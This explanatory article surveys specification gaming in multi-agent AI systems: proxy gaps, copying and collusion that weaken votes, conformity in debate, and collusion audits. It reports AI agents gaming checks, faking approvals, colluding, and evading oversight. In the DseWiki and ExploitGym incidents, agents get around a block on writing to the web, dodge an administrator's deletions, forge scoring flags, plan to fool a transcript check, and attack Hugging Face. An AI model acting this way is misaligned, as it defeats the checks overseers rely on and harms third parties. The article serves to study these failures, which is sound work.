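# Specification gaming by AI agents in multi-agent systems

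## What are specification gaming and a multi-agent pipeline?

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of a task but not its purpose. A clerk who closes complaints unread to reach a daily quota is gaming a specification, and so is a computer program that passes a test by finding the answer sheet. Much of the research on specification gaming in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns one system working alone. Companies now also divide single jobs among groups of AI agents, which allows kinds of gaming that are not possible for a lone agent. For example, an agent can hand in another agent's work as its own or approve work it has not checked.

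*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives a definition that later papers often cite: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The specification is everything that tells an agent what counts as success: the instructions, the tests, any rewards, and the rules for accepting finished work. Krakovna and colleagues used the term about as broadly, and included the agent's training environment as well as its reward. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk instead learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it. The flaw was an assumption about the environment's physics that the designer probably didn't realise they were making.

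The designer's intent also separates gaming from ingenuity. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo surprised experts with an unconventional move, but this was not considered a loophole because its makers wanted it to win at Go. Krakovna and colleagues placed such moves on the same spectrum as the sliding robot and conceded that they had no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Researchers who want to count cases need a firmer rule. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under some evaluation function. This excludes honest failures, which score badly.

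Reward hacking is a related term whose usage varies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats reward hacking, specification gaming, reward gaming, reward overoptimization and reward tampering as synonyms or close relations. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some writers keep "reward hacking" for what happens during training, while others apply it to the exploitation of any evaluation function at any time. For agents that share work, the most convenient usage falls between these and defines reward hacking as specification gaming aimed at a reward signal or an automated check. An agent that writes code to recognise the test cases, and so passes without solving the problem, is hacking a reward. An agent that tells its supervisor it has read a report it never opened is gaming its instructions, though there may be no reward or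 check involved.

### Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error. The learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. It earns a positive reward for bringing the mug nearer the sink and a negative one for breaking it. But if the reward goes up as visible clutter goes down, the robot can earn just as much by hiding things under the table.

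Visible clutter is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true goal of a tidy house. Wang and colleagues put the relation in symbols. Let $x$ be the situation or request and $y$ what the system does in response. Write $r^*(x,y)$ for the value of that response to the people who want the job done, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for the reward that training uses. The proxy gap is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y).$$

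A gap between the proxy $\tilde{r}$ and the true objective $r^*$ can cause problems when they rank two responses in different orders. A proxy that undervalues every response by the same amount does no harm, because the best response still scores highest. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards responses that $\tilde{r}$ ranks high and $r^*$ ranks low.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues explain why this should hold for learning systems. Early in training, responses that score well also tend to be good, because they resemble those in the evaluator's training data. Harder optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual responses that were rare in that data, and for these the score no longer tracks quality. A stronger learner can therefore serve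 its designer worse than a weaker one. Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed.

Developers of large language models (programs that learn from vast quantities of text to produce more of it) use several kinds of proxy. One is a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people prefer and may come to give higher scores to an authoritative tone. Another is a second language model acting as judge, in which case training also rewards answers whose flaws the judge misses. For code and mathematics there are automatic checks, such as unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. These checks are less objective than they look because they reward only the final answer,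 so a guess with made-up reasoning can score the same as a real derivation. The same weakness affects agents that share a job, because a check on the finished output alone cannot show which agent produced it, or whether any agent did the work at all. Showing that requires provenance, a record of who made an output, from what inputs and by what steps.

### The boat race and the copied homework

The classic case of specification gaming involves a single agent. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress round the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle, timing its loop to hit the same three targets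 each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Finishing the race scores higher than circling the lagoon under $r^*$ but lower under $\tilde{r}$. Dharna and colleagues add that the reward was only part of the cause. If the targets had been placed slightly differently, or if there had been no lagoon, the same reward would probably not have taught the agent to go in circles, so a designer has to examine the reward and the environment together.

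Since then, language models have gamed tasks without first training on them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converted a set of classic reinforcement-learning safety tasks into text and gave them to existing models, which earned high visible reward but fell short on safety objectives hidden from them. Further training on the reward widened the gap between visible reward and safety performance, though the paper tested this only on small to moderate-sized models (up to 14 billion parameters).

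Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings closer to office work. In one, a model had to complete several tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the script that would check its answers, saw that the script tested only their format, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a sales agent short of its quota could meet it by logging invalid sales, including one that belonged to someone else.

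Krakovna and colleagues opened their 2020 article with a comparison close to taking credit for someone else's sale. A student who is rewarded for a good mark on homework might copy another student's answers without learning the material. The copied answers may all be correct, but the teacher set the homework so that the student would learn, and used the answers as a proxy for learning. The student exploits another person's work, whereas the boat exploited the layout of a game, so the student's case is closer to what agents in a group can do to one another. The comparison is limited, though, because copying defeats the purpose of homework, while a person who only wants a correct figure may not mind which agent found it.

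*CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for cheating by AI agents, tried telling agents to do their own work, in almost those words. The instruction lowered the average cheating scores of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3, current models from three companies, but brought none of them to zero. It did not lower the score of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### One job, several agents

An agent in this newer sense is a language model that uses tools in a loop, according to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The model reads its instructions and calls a tool, such as a web search or a program that opens files. It then reads the result and decides what to do next, repeating the cycle until it judges the task complete. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines a multi-agent system as several instances of a language model, each with its own separate conversation,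 coordinated through code. Because the conversations are separate, one agent knows what another has done only through a message or a file.

A multi-agent pipeline divides one job among such agents and passes outputs between them. Suppose the editor of a food magazine wants an 800-word article on why olive oil has become expensive, with a source for every figure. She sends the request to an orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. The orchestrator assigns one worker to research harvests, another to research shop prices, and a third to write the draft. A verifier then checks the draft against the sources. If it finds an error, it sends the draft back with an explanation. This repeats until the verifier accepts the draft or the pipeline reaches its limit on attempts. If the verifier accepts the draft, the orchestrator publishes it.

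All of them read and write in one folder, the shared workspace. In other pipelines the workspace may be a message board, a log or a common memory. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) contrasts two arrangements. In one, workers report only to the orchestrator, which passes on what others need. In the other, agents read and write a common store directly, so each can immediately see what the rest have found. Real systems often mix the two, as the olive-oil pipeline does. Acceptance tests are the checks between stages that determine whether submitted work counts as done.

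| Stage | Who does it | What goes into the shared workspace | Acceptance test | What the editor wants from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Two workers | Notes on harvests and on prices | A script looks for a link beside each figure | Someone read the source and copied the figure correctly |
| Draft | One worker | The article | A script counts the words and matches each figure to a note | The article explains the price rise |
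| Fact-check | Verifier | "Pass", or a list of errors | The orchestrator looks for the word "pass" | Every figure agrees with its source |
| Publish | Orchestrator | The final version | The earlier stages all show as complete | Readers can rely on the article |

The last two columns never quite match, and each mismatch is a proxy gap. The pipeline also has more specifications than the one the editor wrote, because the orchestrator writes a new one for every worker. Anthropic advises that each should contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. A verifier needs an equally complete specification. According to Anthropic's account of the patterns, a verifier told only to check whether the work is good will "rubber-stamp" it, and even one with tests to run may try one or two, see them pass and declare success. These warnings come from engineers'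 experience with such systems, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the failures occur.

Anthropic's research feature has a similar structure. A lead agent saves its plan to memory and sends out subagents to search in parallel. It decides whether their findings suffice, then passes everything to a citation agent that matches claims to sources. In an internal Anthropic test, a system with Claude Opus 4 leading several Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. It used about fifteen times as many tokens (the units of text that users pay for) as an ordinary chat. Anthropic still recommends starting with one agent and adding others only where the evidence supports it.

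### Shortcuts, causes and theory

The editor will want to know what the shortcuts in her pipeline are, what causes them, and how far the theory of reinforcement learning explains them. For example, the worker on prices might find the other worker's notes in the folder and submit them as its own research. The verifier might write "pass" without opening a source. The drafting worker might learn from a researcher's message that the script accepts any link, even a dead one, and exploit that.

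Some causes of specification gaming lie in the task. If the only harvest report is behind a paywall, the worker has an impossible task, meaning one it cannot complete by the permitted route, and must either admit this or make something up. *The Troy Moment* (2026) used impossible programming tasks to study what makes an agent stop, ask for help, reinterpret the rules or take a forbidden shortcut. Other causes lie in the group. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found in an experiment that a cheating peer increased cheating in teams of agents, but an honest peer did not reduce it.

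Theory is harder to apply to a deployed pipeline. The boat learned to circle over many rewarded attempts, but a worker in a pipeline usually learns nothing from the acceptance test it faces, so any habit of gaming must come from earlier training or from the situation itself. When agents do train together on a common reward, it is also hard to work out how much each contributed to the result, a problem called credit assignment.

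Dharna and colleagues recount a 2020 case in which a reward that depended on several agents went wrong in this kind of training. One agent set physical tasks for two others and earned more the further the first of them outscored the second. This rule was meant to produce tasks that were hard but possible. In a robotics trial, the task-setter applied much stronger forces to the second agent's joints and made things easy for the first. This widened the gap in scores and so raised the task-setter's reward, but the training failed. The researchers never fully established how the task-setter told the two agents apart.

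## When is reusing another agent's output a shortcut?

Agents in a pipeline are meant to build on one another's work. In the olive-oil example, the drafting worker should write the article from the researchers' notes in the shared folder, and looking up the harvest figures again would only waste money. But if the worker assigned to research prices submits the harvest notes as its own research, the editor gets only one of the two pieces of research she asked for.

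Reusing another agent's output is a shortcut when a step depends on fresh or independent work and the agent presents the reused output as such. Work is fresh if the agent did it for the current job, for example by reading this week's price off a shop's website. It is independent if the agent reached its result without relying on the answer it is checking. Replication, voting, review and measurement all need fresh or independent work, while drafting and formatting usually don't.

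An agent that discloses the reuse has not taken a shortcut. If a verifier reports that it could not open a source and has repeated the worker's figure, the fact-check is unfinished, but the orchestrator knows this and can send another agent. Concealed reuse does little harm when nobody needed fresh work, unless the orchestrator uses its records of who did what to decide which worker gets the harder jobs. A worker that takes credit for another's notes then falsifies the orchestrator's measure of the workers. The sales agent in the experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did much the same when it logged someone else's sale, because its quota measured its own selling.

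The test leaves out motive because a language model's intent is hard to establish, whereas logs can record whether it opened a file.

### Hard cases

Search tools often store results, so an agent that repeats another agent's query may receive the stored copy. That copy is as good as a new search for a harvest total published last autumn, but it may be out of date for the price of a bottle this week. A worker that puts today's date on the stored price has taken a shortcut. If the tool supplied the page without a date and the worker had no other way of knowing its age, the worker made an honest error and the fault is in the tool.

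A second coder who reuses the first coder's function is normally doing the right thing, since a duplicate would be more code to maintain. Sometimes, though, a project commissions two versions of an important calculation to compare their results, in the hope that two programmers will not make the same mistake. If the second coder copies the function, the two programs will agree even where both are wrong. The coder can only know whether copying is acceptable if the orchestrator explains why it wants the function.

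A review is valuable because it may find that the work doesn't do what its author believes it does. A reviewer who repeats the author's summary skips that check, but a reviewer who has read everything and agrees with the author might write nearly the same words. The orchestrator can't tell the two apart from the text of the review, so it needs provenance, such as a record of the files that the reviewer opened.

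The same problem is worse when an agent asked to replicate a result reports the original figures as its own, because a successful replication should produce similar figures. A test that only compares the two sets will therefore pass a copy more reliably than a real replication. An exact match is suspicious if the procedure involves chance, but an honest replicator would get one if it doesn't. Either way, the replication is real only if a new run produced the figures. An agent that lacks the data for a new run can say so, which is an honest failure.

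### What copying does to a vote

The loss is easiest to calculate for voting. The usual argument for taking a vote among several agents is the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem. According to *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026), the theorem applies when voters choose between two options, are equally competent and right more often than not, and do not influence one another. For odd-sized groups, the probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1 as the group grows.

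Suppose that three agents answer a yes/no question and that each is right 70 percent of the time. If they work independently, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

Voting raised accuracy from 70 to 78.4 percent. The three agents are unanimous when all are right or all are wrong, which happens with probability $0.343 + 0.027 = 0.37$.

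Now let the second and third agents each copy the first with probability $c$. If either of them copies, it and the first agent already form a majority, so the group's answer is simply the first agent's answer and is right 70 percent of the time. The group gets the benefit of a real vote only when neither copies, which has probability $(1-c)^2$. Its accuracy is therefore

$$A(c) = 0.7 + 0.084\,(1-c)^2.$$

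When each agent copies half the time, three-quarters of the gain from voting has gone.

| Chance of copying, $c$ | Majority is right | All three agree | A unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 37% | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | 72.1% | 63% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 100% | 70.0% |

When agents copy each other's votes, the group looks more confident as it becomes less accurate. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority leading by $d$ votes is right as $1/(1+(q/p)^d)$, where $p$ is each voter's chance of being right and $q$ its chance of being wrong. For a 3–0 vote with $p = 0.7$, this is 92.7 percent, but only if the votes are independent. If two of the votes are copies of the third, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, so an orchestrator that applies the rule overestimates its accuracy by almost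 23 points.

Adding agents may not improve accuracy. Karge analyses a closely related model, in which an outside opinion leader casts no vote but each voter follows the leader's choice with probability $\pi$. In a pipeline, the first message on a shared board could act as the leader. When the leader is wrong, each voter in our example is right with probability $0.7(1-\pi)$. A large group can outvote the error only if this exceeds one half, which requires $\pi$ to be below about 0.29. Above that value, a very large group reproduces the leader's answers. If the leader is also right 70 percent of the time, the group is then no more accurate than a single agent.

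Votes can lose their independence without any copying. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. He took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The models tended to make the same mistakes. With an average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ of 0.391 between the errors of any two judges, the number of independent votes that the panel was worth is

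$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while unanimous independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. By the same formula, three agents that copy half the time count as about 1.6 independent votes. Kohli's result also means that a shared mistake is weak evidence of copying, and that banning copying doesn't by itself make votes independent.

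### The forms

Agents can pass off existing work in several ways, which the olive-oil pipeline can illustrate.

| Form | In the olive-oil pipeline | What the editor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Copied answers | She wants two separate estimates of the price rise, and one worker hands in the other's | A second opinion |
| Old output relabelled as new | The price worker changes the date on last month's notes | A current price |
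| Unread approval | The verifier writes "pass" without opening a source | The chance to catch an error |
| Claiming an existing file as completed work | A worker finds a file called "harvest notes" and marks its own research as done | Any assurance that the file answers her request |
| Leaving the work to others | Each researcher assumes that the other will check a doubtful figure, and both report that they have finished | The check itself |

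Approving work without reading it is a familiar problem in software, where a programmer proposes a change to shared code by submitting a pull request, which someone else must accept. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that people end up approving agent-written code without properly checking it, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. The paper recommends having an independent agent review the code instead. That would help only if the agent reads the code, and it too would see code that looks right and tests that pass.

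Many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and the humans involved in the others often steer the agent instead of examining its code independently, according to research by Duma and colleagues cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). A missing review is visible in the records, but an unread approval looks the same as a careful one. Approvals can also be reciprocal, as in an experiment called PyBot.

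An agent that leaves the work to others meets the test only if it reports that it has done its part. Economists would call its behaviour free riding, which can also arise in training when a team shares one reward.

### Errors, poor coordination and withheld help

Several other failures produce the same bad output without a shortcut. An agent makes an honest error if it does the work and gets it wrong, or if nothing available to it showed that its material was old or borrowed. Many of the mistakes that Kohli's judges shared were honest errors.

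Miscoordination is a failure to fit together pieces of work that may each be sound. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the invented example of a retailer whose forecasting agent predicts a 300 percent surge in demand for retro games consoles. The inventory agent orders huge quantities, assuming prices won't change, but the pricing agent raises them by 250 percent and the consoles don't sell. Both agents used the forecast as the retailer intended, and neither misreported its work.

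Agents may also fail to share information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes an environment in which each agent needs information that others hold. The sender loses nothing by sharing it, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Some agents nevertheless withheld the information or sent it late. This harms the group much as free riding does, but an agent that withholds information hasn't passed anything off as its own work.

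### Conformity in debate

Conformity is harder to distinguish from copying. A conforming agent adopts an answer because others hold it, often after working out a different one itself. Reid and colleagues warn that this can produce a false consensus, in which agents reinforce an error that none of them held with much confidence at first, and that it can affect a vote if the agents see one another's ballots. The effect on the vote is the same as in the calculation above, whether or not the agent worked out its own answer first.

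Researchers have studied conformity mostly through multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Counting changed answers is a misleading way to measure conformity, because models also change their answers when asked again without seeing the others'. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu et al., 2026) separated the two effects with five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and 4,900 multiple-choice questions. When the copies disagreed on a question, each answered it again under three conditions: with no information about the others, with the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning.

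When only asked to reconsider, the agents changed 37 percent of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3 percent to a peer's answer after seeing what their peers had said. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. When the researchers constructed the four peers' answers themselves, the agents' accuracy was 5.6 percent with no correct peer and 89.2 percent with three.

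The debate did not make the final vote more accurate. Majority voting was right on 77.35 percent of all the questions both after the agents had reconsidered alone and after they had read one another's reasoning, which used 57 percent more tokens. That result covers a single round among identical models, and on the same benchmark, models changed between 12 and 74 percent of their answers without seeing those of other agents. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) summarises work by Choi and colleagues, which also found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answers after controlling for the method of combining them.

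An agent that adopts its peers' wrong answer may still have the information that led to its original answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested agents on questions that require an unstated intermediate fact, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" Agents that had answered correctly on their own then read three scripted peers, who all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The share of agents that gave in was 8 percent for Qwen3.5-4B, 25 percent for Gemma-4-E4B, 39 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 90 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

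Ni and Zou then used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's internal activity partway through its computation into the words it is disposed to produce. They checked whether the intermediate fact (here, Spain) ranked among the top 100 of more than 100,000 possible tokens as the agent began its wrong answer. In the agents that had given in, it did so more often than an unrelated control, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma, and only 3 in Llama. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief. Even so, a count of stated answers can overstate how far a group agrees.

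They also tested hiding the agent's earlier answer from it. When they replaced that answer in the transcript with a note that the agent had submitted one, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority on 89 percent of questions, compared with 8 percent when it could see the answer.

Newer commercial models differ just as sharply. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports 22,500 trials in which a model's prompt included simulated auditors who endorsed a wrong answer. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100 to 43 percent on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and from 100 to 23 percent on the software benchmark SWE-bench. The study had added a logical check to the tasks that a model could pass only by rejecting the auditors' suggestion, so these are not normal scores on those benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the auditors' answer, however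 many auditors there were.

Some models that failed had adopted the auditors' answer, which resembles copying, while others had stopped engaging with the task, which resembles leaving the work to others. A simple accuracy score would not distinguish the two. In some cases, the model reasoned soundly but still reported the wrong answer. No other agents took part, and the auditors existed only as text in the prompt, so the experiment measures how a model reacts to a reported consensus, not how a consensus forms.

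### Collusion and the Colosseum audit

An agent can copy another agent's work without the other knowing, for example by taking a file from a shared folder, whereas collusion requires at least two agents to coordinate against the group's aims. Two reviewers who agree to approve each other's work without reading it are both colluding and taking a shortcut.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, built a way to audit teams for collusion. Their agents allocate software tasks, schedule meetings, or route patients and supplies through hospitals. Each of these problems has an explicit score that the whole team should maximise. Let $F(x)$ be the team's score when its members make the joint choice $x$, and let $x^{*}$ be the best joint choice, or in practice the one the team reaches under normal operation. Now suppose that a coalition, meaning two or more members of the team, makes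 its own choices while everyone else keeps to a baseline, and call the result $x'$. The coalition is $\Delta$-collusive if this costs the team at least $\Delta$:

$$F(x^{*}) - F(x') \geq \Delta.$$

On its own, this measure would count a mistake by two well-meaning agents as collusion, so Nakamura and colleagues used others too. They computed each agent's regret, which is the gap between the reward it earned and the most it could have earned given what the others did. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. They also had another language model read the agents' messages and score them for collusion from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts, its scores matched the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual rater's did.

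The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without any hint that they should collude, and compared the results with the same team's results without it. Across 19 models, the private channel raised the average judge score by 0.51 (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It did not reliably help the pair, whose advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but that count includes gains of any size, and about half would show a gain by chance alone.

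The rise in the judge score also needs cautious reading. On one of the judge's scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one sample message from a private channel, an agent tells its partner which task it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicates. Nakamura and colleagues describe the effect mainly as attempted collusion in communication. They repeated the test 50 times with one model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found a significant gain in advantage, but they had picked that model because its gain looked large in the first round.

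Explicit instructions had a stronger effect. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, and 15 had a judge score at least one point higher. Some agents still planned together but then chose actions that did nothing for the pair. In the hospital setting, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. In further tests, auditing the private channel and verifying agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly.

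The audit can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel. It also assumes that the auditor knows which agents belong to the coalition, which the operator of a real pipeline would have to find out.

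## What have agents done with one another's work in practice?

In the COLOSSEUM audit, the researchers picked the coalition and opened its private channel. Agents in larger systems have coordinated without this setup. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, designed its PyBot experiment for agents that work together, and the agents exchanged approvals. OpenAI designed two other exercises for agents that work alone, but in both, the agents found somewhere to leave messages and began to pool their results, which nobody had intended.

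### Exchanged approvals in PyBot

The PyBot server enforced an approval rule. Agents satisfied it by approving one another's work without the scrutiny the rule was meant to ensure.

This resembles the unread approval in the olive-oil pipeline, except that each agent both gives approvals and needs them. An agent loses almost nothing by approving a colleague's work, and the colleague can soon return the favour. This can happen without any agreement between them, so an exchange of approvals doesn't prove collusion.

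Reciprocal approvals also occur by chance. Suppose five agents each propose one change, and each change goes to one of the other four at random for review. If agent B approved agent A's change, there is a one in four chance that A reviewed B's, however carefully everyone reads. In a team of two, every pair of approvals is reciprocal. An operator who suspects agents of trading approvals instead of reviewing therefore has to compare the number of reciprocal approvals with the number expected by chance, and then check whether the reviewers opened the work.

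### Shared answers on DseWiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers, about 25 years old, that anyone can edit. It had become almost inactive by May 2026, when automated accounts began filling it with pages. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues traced the activity in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026), after searching the web for signs that AI agents were using public sites to communicate.

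Von Arx and colleagues call their account of what the agents were doing a best guess. Agents inside OpenAI had to look up information on the web over several rounds, with a time limit. They could read web pages, but OpenAI had blocked them from writing to the internet. They found a way to write to the wiki anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the task belonged to a test or to training.

The agents began by posting lists of links useful for their tasks. Later, activity jumped and they started to address one another directly, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. Some also tried to predict which questions they would get next. When an agent posted an answer, later agents didn't have to search for it, which helped more because of the time limit.

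In June the wiki's administrator began deleting the pages, which looked like spam. On 19 June, according to the newspaper Mint, one agent warned the others that a clean-up seemed to be working through the pages in alphabetical order, and named a page to try if the current one vanished, with a title beginning "ZZZ". *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, in Gulf News, reports the researchers' estimate that for five days the administrator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Nine times, the agents replaced the wiki's front page with their own collection of links and the administrator restored it.

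Published counts of the activity differ because they measure different things. Von Arx and colleagues found about 18,000 posts across several sites, most of them on DseWiki. Mint, drawing on a Reuters report, gives more than 15,000 edits for DseWiki. A press report, *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, counts 3,700 distinct names that agents gave themselves over six weeks. The number of agents may differ, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. The post totals are probably a little low because the wiki does not keep very short edits and some deleted pages cannot be recovered.

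The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is circumstantial. About half of them chose names that suggested the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", though anyone can choose such a name. Public server information also linked much of the activity to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Von Arx and colleagues believe that OpenAI employees discovered the board in June and that the company stepped in, because the agents' activity plummeted a day later.

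OpenAI first said that it couldn't comment on a report it had not seen, and that Reuters and the researchers had declined to show it the text. It did dispute that some of the activity was a hacking attempt, as Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, had described it. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), by 10 September OpenAI had acknowledged the activity on the German wiki and promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. It had not acknowledged the other sites volunteers had found by then, and much about those sites remained unconfirmed.

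Whether the agents gamed their task depends on what the task was for. A timed look-up test presumably measures how well an agent finds information by itself, but an agent can also score well by copying an answer from a wiki. Von Arx and colleagues use "collude" for cooperation that gave the agents an advantage their developers did not intend. They infer the developers' intention from the block on writing, which is reasonable, though they have not seen the instructions or the scoring rule.

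The wiki's logs record who posted an answer, but not who read it or what any agent finally submitted. They are therefore strong evidence that agents offered one another answers, but weaker evidence of how many agents used them or how much their scores rose as a result. OpenAI holds the records of what agents read and submitted, along with their chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts.

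### Pooled work in the ExploitGym evaluation

More is known about the second OpenAI case because outside researchers saw the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The three published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

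ExploitGym is a benchmark that tests whether an agent can exploit a known weakness in software. To prove it has succeeded, the agent must return a flag, a piece of data that the software protects. The instructions allowed the agent to exploit only one specified weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other route. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another.

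ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible because the target program cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* describes these tasks as impossible by design. According to Wijk and colleagues, the developers did not intend this, and the tasks were included because it is often hard to know in advance whether a weakness can be exploited. Their explanation is more detailed. It also means that the agents were not facing a deliberate test of honesty, and that an agent that reported one of these tasks as impossible would have been right.

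Blocked agents looked for other ways to pass. All of them could reach a service for installing software, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task used the service to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found this improvised message board and sent over a thousand messages. When one agent found it, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

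| Date | Events on the board |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent with an impossible task asks for help, and others reply |
| 9 July | A new agent with the same task joins and starts to assign work |
| 10 July | Most messages now concern ways of deceiving the scorer; an agent posts working credentials for Hugging Face |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents turn to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many runs end, including those of all the attack's known central coordinators |
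| 13 July | Traffic on the board falls sharply |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many early posts were questions. Later, most offered information and ideas, usually about ways to cheat, although some agents helped one another look for legitimate solutions. Agents that discovered they had identical tasks formed teams.

#### A check that did not exist

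Within hours, the agents had used their pooled work to develop a cheat that generated the flag for any task without exploiting anything. The flag was a proxy for a successful exploit.

They went further because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also inspect each run's transcript. They expected it to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Agents on the board called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its generated flag, because the flag would appear too early in its transcript. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at their generated flags.

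Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented this check, so the generated flags would have passed. Most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face therefore went into trying to satisfy a check that the agents only believed they faced. Their belief was reasonable, since the instructions had warned them against other routes. It spread the same way the cheat did. When the newcomer with the same task arrived, PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of the research so far and told it that agents on the board could generate flags but could not use them because the scorer was strict. Sharing the research saved the newcomer from repeating the work, but also passed on a mistake that it might not have made on its own.

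#### The division of labour

The newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It reasoned, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts", and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10 percent of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

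Most of these assignments were about making a generated flag look properly earned. The agents divided the problem into separate lines of research and adopted conventions for working on shared tools, using words such as "owner" to show who was responsible and "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to prevent interference. They also built and maintained general-purpose tools. In effect, they recreated the orchestrator and workers of a designed pipeline, but no human had appointed the orchestrator or approved its plan.

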